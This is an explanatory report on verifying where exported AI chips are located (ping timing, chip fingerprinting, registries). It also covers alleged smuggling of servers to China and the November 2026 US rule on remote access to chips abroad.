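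To exclude a place 20 km away, the landmark would need a reply within 0.13 ms, and the signing and network equipment could easily take longer than that. Another landmark in Johor would have the same problem in the other direction. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not require anyone to solve this problem, since neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is a destination of concern. A licence that names a building in Singapore is more demanding, and someone would probably have to visit the building to confirm that the rack is there.

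### Results on real networks

IAPS illustrates the method with real ping times and two imagined chips, both bought by a Japanese company. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. The first chip is in Tokyo, where it is meant to be, and its signals take 4.665 ms to reach Osaka. IAPS uses one-way times, so it does not divide by 2, and at 200 km per millisecond the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. The company has resold the second chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. Its signals take 24.24 ms to reach Osaka, so it could be up to 4,848 km away, which does not rule out China.

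The example depends heavily on the assumed signal speed. At 300 km per millisecond, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,350 km from Osaka, so the measurement could not rule it out. To take advantage of this, a smuggler in Shanghai would need an almost perfectly straight radio or laser link across the sea, with almost no delay at either end, so the fibre speed seems reasonable for this case. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the problem.

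IAPS tried the stricter speed on other real ping times and found that the test would often fail to clear legitimate chips, perhaps more than half the time. These failures, which it calls false negatives, happen mainly because internet traffic takes roundabout routes. A message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km in a straight line, travelled 11,050 km by way of Stockholm and Munich. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. At fibre speed, a 356 ms round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that result doesn't rule out any location.

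The results are much better with enough landmarks. The implementation note cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450 landmarks. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. But Europe and the United States have some of the densest networks in the world, while the smuggling cases have mostly involved Southeast Asia. The implementation note says that accuracy still needs testing in the countries where it matters.

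A prototype of the full check, in which the chip proves its identity, exists for the H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a landmark network would not need its own buildings. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives distances or error rates, so the prototype shows little more than that an H100 can take part in such a check. Nvidia has since built its own version. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, this is optional software that times the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers and indicates which country the chip is in.

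### Whether the right chip is answering

A quick reply shows that something is near the landmark, but only the signature shows that it is the right chip. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could take the chip to China and leave a small device in Malaysia to sign replies to the landmark.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though a motivated holder might have them. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are more worried because Nvidia did not design the security features around the key to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler.

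Their alternative is to recognise each chip by the tiny irregularities that manufacturing leaves in it, so there would be no key to steal. Before selling a chip, the maker would run a measuring program on it many times and store the results as fingerprints. Later, a landmark would have the chip run the program again, time the response and compare the result with the stored fingerprints.

The program makes the chip's processing blocks race repeatedly to a shared counter and records the order in which they arrive. This order differs from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a starting number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each block take part and how long they wait before each race. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so old answers can't be reused.

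Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 chips, with ten runs for each combination of chip and two seeds, or 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and matched the other two against it. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

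These are good results, but from a small and fairly easy test. The matching procedure always picked the closest of 24 known chips, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject a chip the maker had never registered. A real fleet could have hundreds of thousands of chips, which makes it more likely that two will have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel say they have yet to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

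Timing is a more serious problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back, so the landmark would have to subtract almost all of that time as guaranteed processing time. A holder who ran the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km at fibre speed, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster or irregular run would let a holder move the chip unnoticed, but they do not report how much their run times varied. In its present form, the fingerprint looks promising as proof of identity but unsuitable as the reply that the landmark times. A checker could combine it with a quick signed reply, but the location check would then depend on the key again.

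Two other experiments support the basic idea of fingerprinting. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two chips of the same model by how long each of their processing blocks took to reach shared memory. The averages were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the blocks distinguished the two chips every time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar pattern hardly changed when the chip was working at full load. This matters because a landmark may contact the chip while a customer's job is running. Each comparison used only two chips, so neither experiment is strong evidence about a whole fleet.

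### Costs and the alternatives to timing

Estimates of the cost have risen. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a system could run for several years on less than $1 million in total, with several dozen landmarks at most. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's report gives 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to the same yearly range. IAPS had assumed $2,000 to $6,500 a year for each server, so the later estimates are based on both more landmarks and a higher price for each.

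Even $12.5 million is half a per cent of the $2.5 billion that the buyer in the Southeast Asian case allegedly spent on servers. But these sums cover firmware and landmarks, and investigating chips that fail the location check would cost extra. CSET describes the cost of the whole approach as "feasible but non-trivial", which seems fair.

CSET's September 2026 report, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares timing with other ways of finding a chip. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered site visits by inspectors, holders mailing chips in, video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of electronic location (GPS, network-based methods and pings). In their view, only site visits and pings meet all four criteria at present. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

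Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about mailing chips in. They propose that the government pick chips at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They rate this method "high" for effectiveness, the same as pings and site visits, though they acknowledge that a holder might send a replica or swap the serial numbers. The thousands of replicas in the Southeast Asian indictment give CSET good reason to be wary. Embassy staff could reduce the risk by powering up each chip and checking its signature, a step Avellar and Grunewald suggest for on-site inspections.

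The CSET researchers compared pings with site visits in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that site visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Each scenario was a different combination of assumptions, and the simulation compared only cost-effectiveness. Only a trial on real networks could show how often pings would fail to clear a real chip in Malaysia.

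CSET recommends something like a trial. Companies would at first choose any method that met the four criteria, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would decide later whether to mandate one. Inspectors would still follow up the leads that pings produced. The researchers also say that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention, even though their report cautiously favours the checks.

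### Wrong and missing results

A checker who looks through the timing records will find replies quick enough to exclude restricted countries, replies too slow to do so, and gaps where no reply came. Each can have more than one cause:

| Cause | What the record contains | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route, innocent or deliberate | A valid signature, but a circle too wide to exclude a restricted country | A closer landmark, or an inspection |
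| Compromised landmark | A circle that conflicts with the others, or nothing unusual if there are no others | Independent landmarks nearby |
| Compromised key | A valid signature and a quick reply, exactly as for an honest chip | A fingerprint, or an inspection |
| Chip in transit, in storage, switched off or cut off from the network | No reply | Shipping and maintenance records, or an inspection |

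The implementation note recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings have persisted for hours or days. This prevents false flags caused by temporary congestion. It doesn't help when a chip is where its owner says it is but the provider always routes its traffic indirectly, because the readings will look suspicious every day until there is a landmark closer to the chip.

Deliberate delay looks much like innocent delay in the record. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers added delays to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. The experiment targeted methods that estimate a machine's most likely position. If a chip must instead reply within a fixed time, added delay can only make it fail. A circle of possible locations covering half the globe would be a warning sign, as AI Frontiers suggests, but the Seoul–Shanghai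 timings show that it could also have an innocent cause.

A compromised landmark can report false times. In another experiment that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to move a location estimate by about 700 km. The implementation note favours a method of combining measurements that stays accurate when some landmarks report false times. Landmarks in or near China would give the most precise results for the region but would also be the easiest for Chinese agencies to reach.

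A stolen key is a worse problem than a slow route. Slow routes create extra work for investigators, but a stolen key produces a clean record that gives them no reason to investigate. The checker might notice if the same identity answered from two places at once, but a careful holder would keep the real chip silent. A clean result is therefore more convincing from a holder who has little to gain from cheating than from one with a laboratory and a military customer. IAPS similarly expects even an imperfect system to deter companies that badly want to avoid getting caught, but expects determined states to find ways around it, at some cost and with some risk of mistakes.

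A missing response is the hardest result to interpret. A chip can respond only when it is installed, powered on and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or warehousing. This gap is serious because the servers in the Southeast Asian case allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes. Neither a chip on its way to Shenzhen nor a spare on a shelf in Singapore would respond. The implementation note would require holders to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, so a missing response with no matching report would at least stand out.

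## Matching a chip to a registry of owners and sites

A measured location is useful only to someone who knows where the chip should be. A timing check that puts a chip within 100 km of central Singapore is consistent with a licence for a Singapore data centre, but not with a licence for Bangkok. A chip registry would record where each chip is licensed to be. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators combine timing checks with a centralised registry, and several later proposals do the same.

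### What an entry would hold

The implementation note describes a registry that links a chip's digital identity to its ownership history and expected location. In practice, an entry would need:

- the chip's identity, meaning its model, its serial number and the public key that checks its signatures;
- its current owner;
- its authorised site;
- the date when someone last confirmed each of these facts;
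- every transfer, with the names of both parties.

A registry entry needs the chip's public key as well as its serial number, because anyone can copy a serial number onto a label.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not have a record like this for most chips. It has licence applications and export filings, which list quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. If the Singapore data centre received 64 chips and later sold 20, the bureau's figure would still be 64. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to build a fuller record but would not require it to.

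### One chip from factory to scrap

The registry entry for one of the 64 chips in the Singapore rack would begin at the factory, where the maker gives the chip a key. A server manufacturer then mounts it in a server with seven others and sells the server to a distributor. The registry now has to link eight chip identities to one server, because the invoices and customs forms will probably list only the server.

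The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to the data centre. If the reseller doesn't report its purchase, the entry will still show the distributor as the owner. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that the bureau use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export (shipment from one foreign country to another) and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would help with careless resellers and give the bureau grounds to pursue dishonest ones, but a smuggler would still file a false notice or none.

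The server may then wait in a warehouse for weeks. It cannot answer a timing check there, so the entry should show that it is in storage and when the owner expects to install it. The chip's first signed reply from the Singapore site would confirm the installation.

Repairs also require updates to the registry. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, the Singapore rack would need a new chip about once every three and a half years, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 450 a year. If a technician swaps a chip without updating the registry, the checker will find that a registered chip has stopped responding and an unknown one is replying from the same server, so an innocent mistake will look like a deliberate substitution. A dishonest owner could also hide the sale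 of a working chip by reporting it as broken.

Disposal creates the same opportunity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would address this by counting broken and surplus chips as working chips until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. An export-control registry could adopt the same rule.

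### The Super Micro inspections

The Southeast Asian server case shows how an inspection that relies on paperwork and labels can fail. The company that bought the servers from Super Micro was supposedly storing them in rented warehouses. According to the Department of Justice, the real servers had already gone to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas for an August 2025 audit by Super Micro's own compliance team. They allegedly reused some of them for a later Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two of them allegedly using a hair dryer on the serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant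 allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Ting-Wei Sun, one of the two men accused of moving the stickers, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Fox News reported that Super Micro told investors it is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but the claims about the other two men remain allegations.

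Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by asking for signed replies on the spot. An inspector could have picked ten boxes at random, had the staff unpack the servers and switch them on, and asked a chip in each to sign a fresh number, which no replica could have done. The conspirators could have kept some real servers to show visitors, but even if half the boxes had held real ones, the chance that all ten were real would have been about one in a thousand. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding such a signature check and keeping serial numbers as a quick first screen. They acknowledge that the extra step takes more time and money.

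A remote timing check would have been less useful because the servers were supposed to be in storage, where an honest owner's chips would not have replied either. A registry could have helped by limiting how long a chip may stay in storage, since a company that spends $2.5 billion on servers normally wants to use them. Once the real chips were running in China, a landmark server could have detected them only if their new owners had let them reply, and the owners had strong reason not to.

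Signatures also would not have exposed the false paperwork at the beginning. A real server passing through the buyer's warehouse could have signed correctly from the registered address, even though the registered end user never intended to use it.

### Asking for chips back

Avellar and Grunewald propose that holders mail in chips, which would require a registry so that the bureau could choose serial numbers and contact each chip's owner. They would like the registry to include re-exports, but doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate.

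Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to ship a chip from somewhere else within the 24 to 48 hours allowed. The bureau could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. The receiving embassies and trade offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so the scheme could start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

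Random requests are good at finding large losses but much worse at finding small ones. If 100 of 10,000 registered chips have gone to China, 300 requests have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If one chip is missing from the Singapore rack, five requests have only about an 8 per cent chance of including it. The requests will never include an unregistered chip, however many the bureau makes.

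An organised smuggler might still manage to bring back one chip within the 48-hour deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Bringing dozens back through customs at once would be much harder.

The embassy could not tell from a returned chip what the chip had been used for. The chip's working memory empties when it loses power, so the model and data would be gone before the courier arrived.

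### Who should keep the record

The closest thing to a registry today is a set of separate logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets approved companies receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this scheme to foreign data centres. Each approved data centre must keep an inventory log and report to the bureau twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), these reports include the current inventory, when the items arrived, who received them, and a description of the data centre's current computing. Companies that re-export chips to these data centres must also report, so the bureau can compare the two sets of figures.

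Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, an approved data centre may move its chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites. If the Singapore data centre had this approval, that approval would not let it sell the rack to a neighbour.

These rules are useful for companies the bureau has already vetted, but the smuggling cases mostly involve companies it hasn't. The reports also come only every six months, whereas $510 million worth of servers was allegedly diverted in about three weeks.

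The November 2026 rule creates another set of reports. According to Morrison Foerster, its exemption for American-headquartered companies applies only if the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, reports the transaction. This puts the duty to report on the seller's side, whereas the data-centre scheme also requires the holder to report.

Separate logs work worst when a chip is resold. The seller's log shows that the chip has left, but if the buyer never starts a log, nobody is looking for it. In the central registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the bureau would see a departure with no matching arrival. It could also compare reports from different companies to find patterns of diversion.

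CSET recommends centralising responsibility as well as information. A single entity, which could be the bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would know each chip's intended location, verify its actual location and report any mismatch, however many times the chip changes hands. A reseller's failure to pass on its duties would then not end the checks, though the entity would still have to learn of the sale.

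The two proposals differ over who should run the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald would leave this to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, while CSET prefers a third party certified by the bureau, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better argument, because a chip maker that ran the servers would be collecting evidence against its own customers. The bureau would struggle to do everything itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to fully close its resource gap.

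### Registries for international agreements

Proposals for international AI agreements have to account for governments that might themselves hide chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which data-centre operators would record their chips and locations with a central regulator. Each sale would require an update, and inspectors would visit data centres to look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and Thiergart think the registry could be ready in less than a year.

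Filling it with existing chips would be harder. Scher and Thiergart note that there are already millions of AI chips and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Many are in places where their owners would not want to declare them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.)

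New chips are easier to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies give each chip a unique ID, and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this kind of record to nuclear material accountancy, the system of inventories and inspections that governments use to track uranium and plutonium.

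The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition of member countries. Each member would submit a register of its larger sets of chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects (the links that let chips work together on one job). Owners could not move chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the treaty would also cover chips inside the United States.

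Sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay off the register, because sets this small are hard to find. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP of training in about a week, so some fairly substantial training would take place on unregistered chips. If the Singapore rack held H100s, it would be four times the limit and have to be registered. The draft forbids owners from splitting a rack to get under the limit.

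*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds a field for each chip's declared purpose, and certified third parties would audit high-risk facilities to verify the declarations. Scher and colleagues would use checks separate from their register to determine what the chips are doing. At first, these checks would require inspectors to have continuous physical access. Scher and Thiergart likewise propose a record of each chip's activity alongside the record of owners and locations.

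### What a perfect registry would contain about the workload

Suppose all these problems were solved, and the entries for the 64 chips in Singapore were complete, true and up to date. The table covers the fields in the various proposals.

| Field | What it would establish | What it would reveal about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Which chip it is, and its model | The chip's peak speed |
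| Owner | Who is responsible for the chip | At most a hint, from the owner's line of business |
| Authorised site | Where the chip should be | Nothing |
| Dates | How long the chip has been there | With the peak speed, an upper limit on size |
| Transfers | Who had the chip before | Nothing |
| Repair and disposal | Whether the chip can run | That there is no workload, if the chip is out of service |
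| Interconnects | Which chips can work closely together | How many chips could efficiently share one job |
| Declared purpose | What the holder told the registry | The holder's own description |

The upper limit on workload size is not very informative. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 64 chips could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, but the registry entries would be the same if the chips had been idle all year. The owner's name is also a weak hint about the workload, especially when the owner rents the chips to someone else.

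The declared purpose is the only registry entry directly about use, and the holder supplies it. The data-centre scheme already relies partly on such declarations. To get approval, a data centre must acknowledge in writing that it will use the chips only for authorised purposes and, unless specifically authorised, not for activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts, such as weapons development. A false statement could help prosecutors later if other evidence showed how the chips were really used.

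A true statement of purpose may not help at all, because it can be broad enough to cover very different workloads. If the port-logistics company had declared its purpose as "analysis of satellite photographs", the statement would have been accurate when the company was counting container ships and still accurate after it began training the model to find missile launchers.

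## Finding out who is using a chip remotely

The port-logistics company in the Singapore example has remote access to the rack it rents, meaning that it uses the chips over a network without possessing them. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload photographs and a training program, leave the chips to run, and download the finished model. They could do this from across the street or from Shenzhen, since a 50-millisecond connection delay makes no difference to a job that lasts for days.

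A timing check measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a landmark server, and does not involve the customer's computer. The registry entries would also be correct when a customer uses the chip remotely, because the data centre still owns the rack and keeps it at its authorised site. The data centre can see the internet address a customer connects from, but the customer can hide its real address by connecting through a relay. A Chinese company may also have staff in Singapore who connect from there.

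### Two rentals from Nscale

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent will get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, values Nscale's deals with Chinese customers, including Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, at about $3 billion. The figure for Tencent comes from unnamed sources, so it is less certain than a figure in a contract or company filing.

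Under the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, Tencent would have needed a licence to buy these chips from an American exporter, even for delivery in Indonesia. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), that requirement stayed in force after the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips. But the requirement applied to obtaining the chips themselves, and Tencent was only going to rent them.

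The evidence is better for a second rental, in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) uses a company filing to describe how ByteDance used chips in an Nscale data centre there. The customer, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

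A checker who looked into the Norwegian chips would have correctly found that they were in Norway, in a British company's data centre, and rented to Spring, a customer in Singapore. The checker would have had to ask who owned Spring to discover the Chinese company behind the rental.

*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) attributes the November 2026 U.S. rule largely to the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A location check could help to establish whether the chips went to China, but it would not show whether chips that stayed outside China served Chinese customers over a network.

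### Why renting did not count as an export

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands, but someone who rents a chip remotely receives only the results of a computation. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that the bureau did not consider software exported when foreigners used it on an American server without being able to download it.

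The 2009 opinion predates the modern AI industry. Few people then would have seen rented computing as a substitute for owning a restricted chip. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was describing cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Renting is also less risky than smuggling for the customer, who needs no false paperwork and can call the provider when a chip breaks.

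Congress began to address the problem before the bureau did. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the vote partly to a perceived gap in the bureau's powers. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. The bureau has since acted under its existing powers.

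### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote-access rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

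The rule requires a licence to move or transfer the chips, depending on whom the receiving data centre will serve. It does not directly make remote access an export, although news reports often describe it that way. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply, directly or indirectly, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This includes companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are embargoed, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

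The threshold applies to what the data centre provides, so the size of a shipment doesn't matter. A dealer sending a single server to a data centre that already serves a large Chinese customer would apparently need a licence.

Manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign products. A foreign-made product normally falls outside US export rules if its share of controlled American content is small enough. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a server assembled in Taiwan with American chips is subject to the same requirement as the chips alone.

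### The threshold in chips

The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip performs twice as many of them and each counts for half as much. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high, but TPP excludes them because they assume the chip can skip half the multiplications in a calculation.

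Applicants for export licences must calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-regulation site. If the new rule uses the same sum, 758 H100s would total just under 12,000,000, and one more would bring the total above that. The slower H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot has a TPP of about 12,100, so it would take roughly 990 of those to reach the same total.

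Newer chips reach the line sooner. Nvidia's GB200 generation comes in racks of 72 AI chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000:

72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000 TPP per rack

12,000,000 / 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

The threshold is equivalent to 300 chips, so four full racks are just under it and a fifth would take the total well over.

Both of Nscale's reported deals would be far above the threshold. Even at the GB200's rating, the 6,000 newer chips in Indonesia would come to 240,000,000 TPP, or 20 times the threshold. The B200s in Norway are rated at about 36,000 each, so 2,000 of them would come to six times the threshold. The Singapore rack is at only about a twelfth of the threshold, though a customer could do a good deal of fine-tuning on it.

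TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can have at once without a licence, but not how long they can keep it. Someone who rents 700 H100s for a year can do about 45 times as much arithmetic as someone who rents 800 for a week, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold.

### Linked sites, later changes and the February deadline

A provider cannot get under the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider ran 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in nearby Johor as one system, they would count as 800.

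The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would make the totals easier to calculate. But if the rule works as described, a customer could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of two unconnected data centres, perhaps under different subsidiaries' names. Two independent providers might not know that they were serving the same company. Chips in separate data centres cannot easily work together on one large training run, but each site could run many smaller jobs.

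The duty to get a licence continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, then wants to rent 800 of them to a Shanghai company's subsidiary. The chips would stay where they are, but the data centre would need a licence because the change counts as a transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, has to apply, even if they took no part in the original sale.

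Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips would be a severe penalty for a fast-growing provider, but less of a threat to one that already has all the chips it wants. Shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect must arrive by 21 December to avoid the new requirements, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

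The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the customer's nationality. It covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them, so the owner of the Singapore rack would now need a licence to sell it within Singapore. The exemption for companies with American headquarters depends on monthly reports. Nscale is British, so the exemption would not cover chips it imported into Indonesia for itself. In Norway, Nscale would need a licence only because of who the customer was and how much computing power that customer received.

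The requirement lets the bureau ask about customers before chips reach the region. It also pressures governments, because the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions under the rule.

The remote-access clause appears not to cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. Regulating a Chinese company's rental of a chip in Virginia, for example, is closer to what the Remote Access Security Act would allow.

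### What a provider needs to know

To apply the rule, a provider must know who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, and how much computing power it can use. The provider can get the customer's name from the contract and check it against company registers and bank details. These checks would have been enough to confirm that Spring was a real company in Singapore.

Ownership is harder to establish because the provider must trace it through every holding company to the ultimate parent, sometimes in places where shareholders' names are secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. The licence requirement itself is narrower and depends on where a headquarters is located. A Singapore company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder would deserve a closer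 look, but that shareholding alone would apparently not trigger the requirement. Companies operating in several countries may also dispute where their real headquarters is.

The word "indirectly" means the inquiry also covers customers' customers. A data centre may rent chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a reseller, which sells time on them to a laboratory in Beijing. The data centre's contract names only the cloud company.

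Capacity is the easiest of the three for the provider to check, at least when a customer reserves whole chips. Contracts specify how many chips the customer can use, and the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps a record. The total is harder to calculate when many customers share a pool of chips and each one's share changes from minute to minute. It also depends on whether customers count separately or together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to companies, in the plural, while the rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", so a cautious provider would count all its Chinese customers together.

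A location check supplies none of this evidence. At most, it supports the sum by confirming that the chips in the provider's records exist and are at the site. The provider holds the contracts and scheduling records, and the customer holds much of the evidence about its owners, so the bureau would have to request documents or audit the companies to check their claims.

Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, the answer also has nothing to do with what the chips compute. Here are three imaginary customers of a data centre in Singapore:

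| Ultimate parent's headquarters | H100s rented | Work | Licence needed under the remote-access clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 768 | Training a customer-service chatbot | Yes |
| Shanghai | 64 | Training a model to find missile launchers | No |
| Singapore | 768 | Training a model to find missile launchers | No |

Other export rules on weapons work may still apply to the last two customers, but the provider's evidence about names, owners and capacity would not reveal that work.

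The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless justifies the rule by how the chips could be used. It warns that large amounts of rented computing power could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". A threshold based on the customer's nationality and capacity is a proxy for those uses. It is sensible if the main worry is Chinese companies training the most powerful general models, which takes many chips, but it is much less suitable for military work that needs only a few.

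### Supporters and industry

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". Supporters have a strong argument that the earlier policy was inconsistent, because it forbade a Chinese company to buy a server in Indonesia but allowed it to rent the same server for as long as it liked.

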